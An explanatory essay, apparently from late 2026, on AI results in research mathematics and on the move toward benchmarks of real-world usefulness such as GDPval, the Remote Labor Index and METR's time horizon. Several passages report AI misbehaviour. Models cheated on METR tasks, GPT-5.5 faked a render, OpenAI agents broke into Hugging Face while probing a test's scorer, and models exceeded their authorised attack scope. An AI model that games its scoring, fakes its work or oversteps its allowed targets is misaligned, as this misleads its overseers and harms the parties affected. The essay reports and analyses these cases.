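In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one) from their own current research. To avoid testing models on problems with existing solutions they could reuse, they chose questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and they gave entrants a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. After expert review, about five of the solutions by OpenAI's internal model were still judged correct. Aletheia produced six solutions that a majority of its assessors accepted.

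Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed the quality of these proofs. Some were terrible and some quite good. A few resembled proofs in the literature, and a couple took a different approach from the official proofs. Nobody had an effective way to judge how novel each one was.

First Proof answers the objection that models only repeat what they have read. But as with olympiad problems, a solution was guaranteed to exist, because the mathematicians already had proofs of all ten lemmas. They had also decided which lemmas were worth proving.

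FrontierMath shows how much it matters that a problem has a known solution. On Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's benchmark, where the problem writers know the answers, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but even if half the original problems had been impossible to score on, excluding them would only have raised the first score to about 10%. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath set of 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 2, or 3%, in the official run.

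### Problems that people had tried hard to solve

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled one of the questions that Erdős and many others had cared about. Mark n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly 1 apart. A 10 × 10 grid with spacing 1 has 180 such pairs, and a k × k grid has 2k(k − 1), a little under two per point. Cleverer arrangements do better, but Erdős conjectured that the number is at most

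n^(1 + o(1)),

which means that in the long run it grows more slowly than n^1.01, n^1.001 or any other fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements that beat one of those powers. It built them with algebraic number theory, which has no obvious connection to points on a plane. Because the method was so new, many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal, Liu writes. In 2025 Wei had said that models struggled with combinatorics because it often needs leaps of insight, and this was a combinatorics problem.

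Larger claims followed. This is how the best-known ones stood around the end of November 2026:

| Announced | Claim | Checking so far | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false (OpenAI) | Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument | Little |
| September | A fluid can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force (OpenAI) | Lean, about 230,000 lines | Whether the Lean statement matches the real problem, and who deserves credit |
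| November | The same without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | The authors' own Lean code, about 600,000 lines | No independent check, and the numerical part is unreleased |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis is true (Alpöge with Claude) | Several independent Lean checkers, about 17 million lines | Why it is true |

The two fluid results concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the Millennium problems is whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports OpenAI's claim that its example satisfies statements C and D of the prize's official wording. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* objects that the prize is for the version without an outside force. So even if the proof is correct, OpenAI's claim to have solved a Millennium problem is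 still in dispute.

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero have real part exactly 1/2. In October OpenAI announced a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result, that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. The real parts control how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. For primes up to 10^80, the weaker result limits the error to something like 10^70 and the full hypothesis to something like 10^40, ignoring smaller factors. Human experts have since worked through the October proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

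Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime. He calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. As late as August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though it had produced a partial result.

### What is left of the objection

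Wei's argument from hours no longer holds. OpenAI made its Navier–Stokes claim about 14 months after his model's olympiad result. The work took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, plus 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. If every agent ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours in less than four days. Wei had guessed that such problems needed up to hundreds of thousands of hours of human thinking, so he may have been about right on the amount of work but wrong on how long a company would take to do it. Most of OpenAI's October results needed far less, with the average one using computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

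The guarantee still matters a great deal. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%, compared with five problems out of six at the 2025 olympiad. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. A model that solves one problem in ten is extremely useful for working through a long list, but much less useful to someone who needs one particular answer.

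People still seem to choose most of the important problems and directions. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, picked the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he said. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But this may be changing too. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October release are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

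It is too early to tell whether models can build theories as well as solve problems. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant fields (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The October proof apparently did not need a new theory. Keating says it combines many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. If the proof contains new concepts that mathematicians can use elsewhere, the claim that models only solve problems will be hard to defend. The claim survives if the proof is an enormous combination of known tools, but in that case Tao's reason for prizing the problem was mistaken.

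Models are weakest at explaining their results. Wei called the style of his model's olympiad proofs "a little atrocious", but said OpenAI knew how to fix it and hadn't tried very hard. Sixteen months later, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Alpöge does not fully understand the proof himself. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised the doctorate of a mathematician with a rival human proof, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state.

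Some critics go further and deny that it is a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. This seems too strong. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct certificate removes that assumption from all of them, even if no one can follow it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that most mathematicians wanted insight from the problem. They had believed the hypothesis for decades and hoped to learn why it holds.

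### Whether the olympiad predicted any of this

The order of events supports treating the olympiad as an early sign of progress in research mathematics. The gold medals came first, followed by contest-like Erdős problems, First Proof's lemmas and then questions that had defeated experts. The two companies whose systems scored 35 points in 2025 also had similar results at First Proof seven months later, where one solved about five lemmas and the other six. People who took the medals as a warning that research mathematics was next made better predictions than those who relied on the 1,000-fold gap.

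However, the systems changed a great deal in those months. OpenAI's 2025 model worked for hours without tools or internet access, while the company's Navier–Stokes agents ran code, read material online and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Nobody could have told from the olympiad scores that OpenAI would build such a system or spend millions of dollars running it on one problem. And if models were improving at everything, they would have passed the easier test first even if the two tests were unrelated.

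Liu's notes contain some evidence that a high olympiad score is not enough for research. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, but when Liu's colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro to prove a statement about algebraic groups, it gave a wrong proof. They then ran GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, their harness for repeatedly writing, checking and revising proofs, and had a correct one in 44 minutes. GPT-5.5 Pro alone also failed to solve a question about matroids, a type of combinatorial structure, which a larger harness, Danus, solved in about five days. Liu works on these harnesses and picked the examples, so they can't establish how often a harness helps, but they show that a model can score near the maximum on olympiad problems and still fail at research for reasons the olympiad doesn't measure.

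The gold medals were therefore good evidence that research results might come soon, but they did little to predict which systems would produce them. Much the same may be true of other tests that models passed in 2025.

### Why research mathematics came next, and who checks it

OpenAI turned to harder mathematics partly because it had run out of contests. In 2025 Wei said his model was already better at the Putnam, the main American university contest, than at the IMO, because the Putnam gives less time per problem and relies more on knowledge. He thought the next challenge was problems that take longer. In the March conversation, Mark Chen said that over years of progress, models had come to work on their own for longer and longer. Research mathematics was the obvious next step.

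Moving from olympiad problems to research mathematics also required the fewest changes. Correctness is still objective in principle, and Liu points out that there is no noise from the physical world. A company could keep the provers, verifiers and Lean tools it had built for olympiad problems, and mathematicians had already written down thousands of open questions.

Mathematical results vary enormously in how hard they are to check. In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their places. Anyone can check the table without knowing how Claude helped find it, because comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows takes about 149 million simple comparisons, which a laptop can do in about a second.

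On 6 October OpenAI published its 372 families of results as 722 manuscripts. If a referee needed one working week for each, checking them all would take about 14 years of full-time work. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction in the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

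By late November about 42% of the main results did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those without one. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checker in which one agent proposes errors and another tests them, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. He doesn't say how the 11 were chosen, so the error rate for the whole set could be much lower.

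Bad writing makes a paper slower to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems says that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed, however, that citations of other people's work had improved in the manuscripts he looked at.

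Tao said in March that the amount of automation people can use before it produces slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is". Lean is the most stringent check available. After Alpöge's announcement, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified 17 million lines in only a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

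But as with translated olympiad problems, people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the intended problem. That is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which fits in a sentence. It is harder for the Navier–Stokes problem, which has conditions on the flow, its energy and any outside force. Critics of OpenAI's proof dispute whether its Lean statement matches that problem.

Research problems also make awkward benchmarks. Each one works only once, since a solved problem is no longer open. Outsiders can't calculate a fair success rate unless companies publish their failures. OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, and Sutherland wants it to also publish the thousands its model failed to solve.

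This kind of testing can also hurt the people who supply the problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a related problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies. Alessandro Masullo, the mathematician with the rival Riemann proof, worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him. Tao has warned that mathematicians may stop sharing early ideas if companies treat famous open problems as benchmarks. The olympiad avoids this risk because the students hand in their scripts before the models start.

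## Why developers are turning to measures of usefulness

By April 2026, models were close to the olympiad's maximum score, and OpenAI's Pachocki cared most about usefulness in the real world. OpenAI also gave its models research problems, but it did not make harder mathematics its main goal. Over the previous year, people at OpenAI had given several reasons for looking beyond contests: models were running out of points to gain, training on a single subject had weakened the link between a score and general ability, and models seemed good enough to change the economy. Only the last is a reason to measure usefulness in particular.

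### What the developers said

In April 2025 the OpenAI researcher Shunyu Yao, in *The Second Half*, divided the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers invented training methods and proved them on games and exams. Reinforcement learning now worked on so many kinds of task, from olympiad mathematics to using a mouse and keyboard, that Yao thought another new method mattered less than deciding what to train models to do and how to measure progress. (He already listed IMO gold among AI's achievements, three months before any system had won one.)

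AI had beaten people at chess, Go and the bar exam without changing the economy much, and Yao blamed the way researchers test it. In a benchmark, a model usually completes each task without human input, while a real assistant has to keep talking to the person it works for. Benchmarks also treat tasks as unrelated, whereas an engineer who has fixed fifty bugs in a program will probably fix the next one faster. The olympiad has both features, since contestants work alone and solving one problem doesn't help with the next.

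On OpenAI's podcast in August 2025, a month after the gold medals, Pachocki described two problems with measuring progress. The first was that models were now among the best entrants in the hardest school contests, which left little room to measure anything. The second was that developers could make a model disproportionately good at mathematics. His colleague Szymon Sidor suggested looking at how people use ChatGPT. He considered this an imperfect measure, but one that keeps researchers honest because users want help with everything, not only with what researchers like. Pachocki said usage figures would miss discoveries that many people could use but that took far more computing power than any user would pay for, which he hoped models would make.

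He and Mark Chen repeated both complaints in September, in an interview with the venture-capital firm a16z, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025). They no longer cared much about going from 96% to 98% on an old test. They traced the specialised training to reinforcement learning, which lets a company make a model an expert in a chosen subject. They admitted to "a little bit of a deficit of great evaluations" and said the next ones would involve real discoveries and economically relevant results. But they still called contest results that year's most exciting sign of progress.

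By April 2026 the economic argument had become the main one. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that models were not as smart as people in every way but could already change how people do research, applied science and other valuable work, and that he felt "a lot of urgency" about this. He would still be personally impressed by a discovery, an idea that would have intrigued him if someone on his team had come up with it.

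These arguments support different conclusions. If saturation were the only concern, developers could switch to harder problems, which mathematics has in endless supply. Specialised training is a reason to distrust any test that a company can train for, including tests of office work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page of September 2026, credits the model's professional skills partly to training aimed at professional settings. That is a sensible way to build a product, but it can make a workplace test score a poorer guide to general ability, as can happen with a mathematics score. The belief about the economy is different because it would justify measuring usefulness even if no model had ever scored above 20 points at the IMO.

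### The commercial motive

Yao wrote that people in the first half had solved games and exams, while those in the second would get to build companies worth billions or trillions of dollars by turning intelligence into useful products.

Pachocki's interviewer raised the subject of Anthropic's early success with programmers. Pachocki answered that OpenAI had worked on coding products but treated them as secondary. Since ChatGPT took off in 2023, he said, most of the research had been aimed at future systems and had increasingly diverged from the company's short-term product plans. He said the recent refocusing was meant to finally deploy what the research had produced. A company might say this because it believed its models were ready or because it had to catch up with a competitor, and both could easily be true of OpenAI.

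Two facts suggest that the shift is not entirely marketing. When OpenAI published its first large test of office work, a model by Anthropic scored highest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also made a similar change to its Intelligence Index, a combined score that many people use to rank models. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it removed AIME 2025, along with one test of general knowledge and one of competition coding, and added tasks such as producing documents and spreadsheets.

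### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test of office work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total earnings, as long as at least 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. An average task takes an expert seven hours.

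In one of them, the model acts as a sound technician for a touring band. It must draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians, showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, so that each venue can set up before the band arrives. Some requirements are as definite as an olympiad answer, such as placing the drummer's monitor at about ten o'clock and numbering the monitors anticlockwise from stage right. But whether a stage crew could read the plan at a glance is a matter of judgement.

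An expert in the same occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that model.

The method is slow. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the team collected three attempts per task from each model and had three experts grade each attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model on its own would take one person about a working year. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, when chance agreement would be about 50%. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That five-point gap, which Patwardhan and colleagues present as small, is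 about a quarter of the experts' 21-point margin over chance.

Appearance counts for a lot on GDPval. Claude did best on layout and slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When the team told it to check its work and look at the pages as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five points, although it had not become any better at law or accounting. A client would mind the black squares, so the improvement matters, but it shows that a GDPval score can rise for reasons that have little to do with reasoning ability. At the olympiad, by contrast, OpenAI's model got full marks for badly written proofs.

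What a score is worth to an employer depends on how long it takes to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who tries the model first and does the task personally if the result is no good. With a single try, the expected time is

r + (1 − w) × H,

where H is the time the task takes without AI, r is the time for reviewing the model's work, and w is the chance that the work is good enough. Take H as seven hours and r as one. At the first best score the worker needs about 4.7 hours, and at GPT-5.5's score about 2.1. (This treats every win or tie as acceptable work, and it assumes that the reviewer can tell.) The model saves time only if r is less than w × H. An IMO score has no such term, because the graders' time costs the contestant nothing.

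By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped GDPval from its own tables for GPT-6 Astra without giving a reason. The test may already have become too easy, although Patwardhan and colleagues had described it as having no upper limit. They had foreseen this and suggested replacing the human baseline with ever stronger models.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with one another and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600. In late November Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. On the usual chess scale, being 266 points ahead of the DeepSeek model means winning about 82% of comparisons with it. The next two models had 1857 and 1856, well within the margin of error of 26 or so. No OpenAI model was in the top 15. This method can rank models for as long as they differ, but it doesn't show whether any of them does the job as well as a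 person, which is what GDPval was meant to measure.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, draws on paid jobs that freelancers had already done. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240. Each comes with the client's brief, the files and the finished human work. The average project took 28.9 hours, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and the median price was $200. The work includes video, audio, 3D models and engineering drawings. The team left out anything that required physical labour or talking to the client.

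The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5%. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% (initially 16.1%), Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The highest of these rates represents fewer than 40 projects.

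GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval and in 6% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use real work and compare the model's output with a paid professional's, yet they could have led someone in 2026 to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5.5 was useful. The tests differ in several ways. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer and need file types that models handle badly. GDPval's prompts contain all the context that a model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse with less of it. The two teams also gave the model different software. The published scores don't show how much each of these differences matters.

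The result of the expected-time formula is less discouraging. With w at 15.8% and H at 28.9 hours, trying Fable 5 first saves time on average as long as checking its work takes less than about four and a half hours. The true limit is probably lower, because models are more likely to succeed at the shorter projects.

Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026). They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. Working out what the client needs is part of the job, and in these tasks somebody has already done it. Olympiad problems are even more limited in this way.

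### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task a model can finish. It collects tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and it times skilled people on them or, where nobody has done a task, estimates the time. Each model then makes several attempts, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and k describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, and the model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

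For a company that wants a long-term goal to guide its work, this measure has an advantage over GDPval because it puts a two-minute task and a two-day task on one scale. Pachocki and Chen said in September 2025 that they were particularly interested in how long a model can work on its own. They estimated that school contests require one to five hours of reasoning, and they wanted models to work for longer than that.

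METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts the time horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with a doubling every 89 days since 2024. (A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.) Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR could not give a more exact figure for Mythos because, as it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May, values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So this measure is saturating as well. Fixing it would require many more tasks that take a skilled person days, and METR would have to pay people to do them.

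### What goes missing without proofs

The main drawback of measuring usefulness is that success is harder to judge. Pachocki said in April that mathematics had been such a good target because it is much easier to tell whether you have solved a mathematics problem than whether you have produced a good piece of software.

METR had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, a difference equal to 13 months of progress at the doubling time METR measured in January. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

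An olympiad grader can read the whole argument, even when a contestant tries to bluff, as some models mostly did in early 2025. An automatic check of practical work usually tests only the result. If a program has to pass certain tests, a model can write a good program or find a way to pass them without writing one, and both get the same score. Mistranslated Lean statements are a similar weakness, but people at least know which few lines to check for them.

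Tests of practical work can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's change to the code counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. It is called "Verified" because people screened all 500 problems, and for a time nearly every launch announcement included a score. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

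That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. If the flawed tests rejected every reasonable solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model could do better only by guessing or remembering the details that the tests check. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so the top of the scale partly measured contamination. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Mathematics tests contain errors too, and Epoch AI had to correct its own FrontierMath. But a mathematician can show that an answer is wrong, while deciding whether a software test is too strict can depend on what somebody meant by a bug report years ago.

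AI models can now grade olympiad proofs fairly well, but they are not ready to grade freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges scored the projects two to three times too high. It also describes how GPT-5.5 faked a render, the finished picture of a 3D design, in one project. The Center for AI Safety still relies on people to do the grading.

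Companies also report results on internal tests that nobody outside can run. GPT-6 Astra's launch tables include internal benchmarks for design, data science and database work. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI changed several numbers in the tables after publishing them. OpenAI raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal security test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was looking into reversing the change because the higher score came from a setting that customers can't buy. It also briefly altered the FrontierMath scores of Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which made Astra look further ahead. These may all have been honest mistakes in a hurried launch, but readers have no outside results to compare the internal scores with, as they do for FrontierMath.

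The size of Astra's advance also varies across the public workplace tests. In OpenAI's tables, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office software, more than double Sol's 18.1%. The gains were much smaller on the software test DeepSWE, from 72.7% to 74.1%, and on a version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, from 60.9 to 61.2. Which test is most relevant to a buyer depends on the work done in their office.

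### Useful to whom

A model can do well on all these tests without making anyone better off. Some researchers therefore measure what happens after people start using it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang studied software development, and MIT Sloan described their findings in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). McKinsey surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026*. Results are ordered here by their distance from the model, so these two sets appear below those of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

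| What someone measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether experts rate a finished task at least as highly as a professional's | 84.9% of comparisons (GPT-5.5) |
| Whether a client would accept a whole freelance project | 15.8% of projects (Fable 5) |
| How much coding activity there is | Up by as much as 180% |
| How much software gets released | Up by 30% |
| Whether firms report any effect of AI on earnings | 37% of firms, the same as a year earlier |

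Coding activity rose by 180%, to 2.8 times its earlier level, while releases rose to 1.3 times theirs. One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work, which also includes reviews, meetings and decisions about what to build. If coding takes up 36% of the time needed for a release, and everything else stays as slow as before, then coding 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole release only 1.3 times. Much of the extra activity may also be of little value, or it may lead to releases later. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found no matching rise in downloads, so perhaps few people wanted even the additional releases.

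McKinsey's flat 37% looks worse for AI than it is. In the same survey, the share of companies with over $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%, so companies were doing more with AI. The 37% is the share of firms that report any effect at all, so a firm whose gain grew from tiny to enormous counts the same in both years. Still, if models had become capable enough by April to change the economy, as Pachocki believed, at least a few more firms should have noticed an effect by August.

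OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, covers the same marketplace as the Remote Labor Index but examines what clients asked for. Demand had shifted between kinds of work, and projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. An agent that could complete every project in the index would presumably take work from freelancers, but so far some of the money has gone to people who do new kinds of work with AI. Both organisations stand to benefit from that finding, and clients with large budgets may simply have been the first to ask for AI.

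Results further down the table matter more but reveal less about the model. Earnings also depend on prices, managers and competitors, and they arrive late. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity took decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval because figures on adoption and growth lag so far behind. A research team choosing between two training methods this week can't wait for next year's accounts, so OpenAI has to guide its research with the measures at the top of the table, even though it may care most about those at the bottom.

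### Staying within the task

The olympiad does not test whether a model will misbehave. A model that writes a proof without tools has no way to do harm, and the graders see only the proof. An agent at work has passwords, files and an internet connection, so its owner needs to know that it will do what they asked and nothing else.

The distinction became hard to ignore in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

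By the end of September, OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Astra's perfect result evidently did not guarantee that its successor would be fit for release, and a score of 42 points at the IMO by GPT-6.1 itself would not have changed the decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

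An agent's conduct also has to be scored differently. At the olympiad an average is a fair summary, because a failed attempt at Problem 6 loses only seven points. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in one task out of a thousand. It would most likely finish a 200-task test with a perfect record. But if customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would overstep about a thousand times a day, and a single one of those could cost more than all the other tasks earned.

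GDPval and the Remote Labor Index miss this almost as completely as the olympiad does, because their graders compare finished work and don't see how the model produced it. Some newer tests go further, such as Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, which counts the objectives that an agent completes without breaking any of the rules set for it. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every requirement.

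### Keeping mathematics in the mix

Pachocki did not propose to stop measuring mathematics. The best argument for keeping mathematics tests is that their weaknesses differ from those of practical tests. A mathematics score doesn't measure layout, dealings with clients or conduct. But formatting faults such as black squares don't lower it, experts rarely disagree about whether a proof is complete, and at the IMO an international jury picks the problems without consulting any AI company.

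This makes it a useful check on the other scores, because two scores together can support conclusions that neither supports alone. Suppose a new model gains ten points on a test of office work but none on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Better formatting or practice on office tasks then becomes a more likely explanation than better reasoning. If both scores rise, that is some evidence of a broader improvement, although the company may just have trained for both.

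The olympiad can no longer measure progress in the strongest models, which have reached its maximum score. Testing them requires research problems, whose solutions are hard to check. The six yearly problems still work for smaller and cheaper models. NVIDIA's score of 30 out of 42 in 2026 left plenty of room for improvement, and customers who can't afford the best model may care more about performance in that range.

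Mathematics might even become a better measure if companies lost interest in it. If they all turned to office work, their models might differ less in how heavily they had been trained for mathematics, and scores would once again rise without special effort to raise them. There is little sign of this happening soon. Five months after Pachocki announced the change of north star, the opening paragraph of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement gave the model's FrontierMath score and mentioned its help with long-unsolved mathematical problems.
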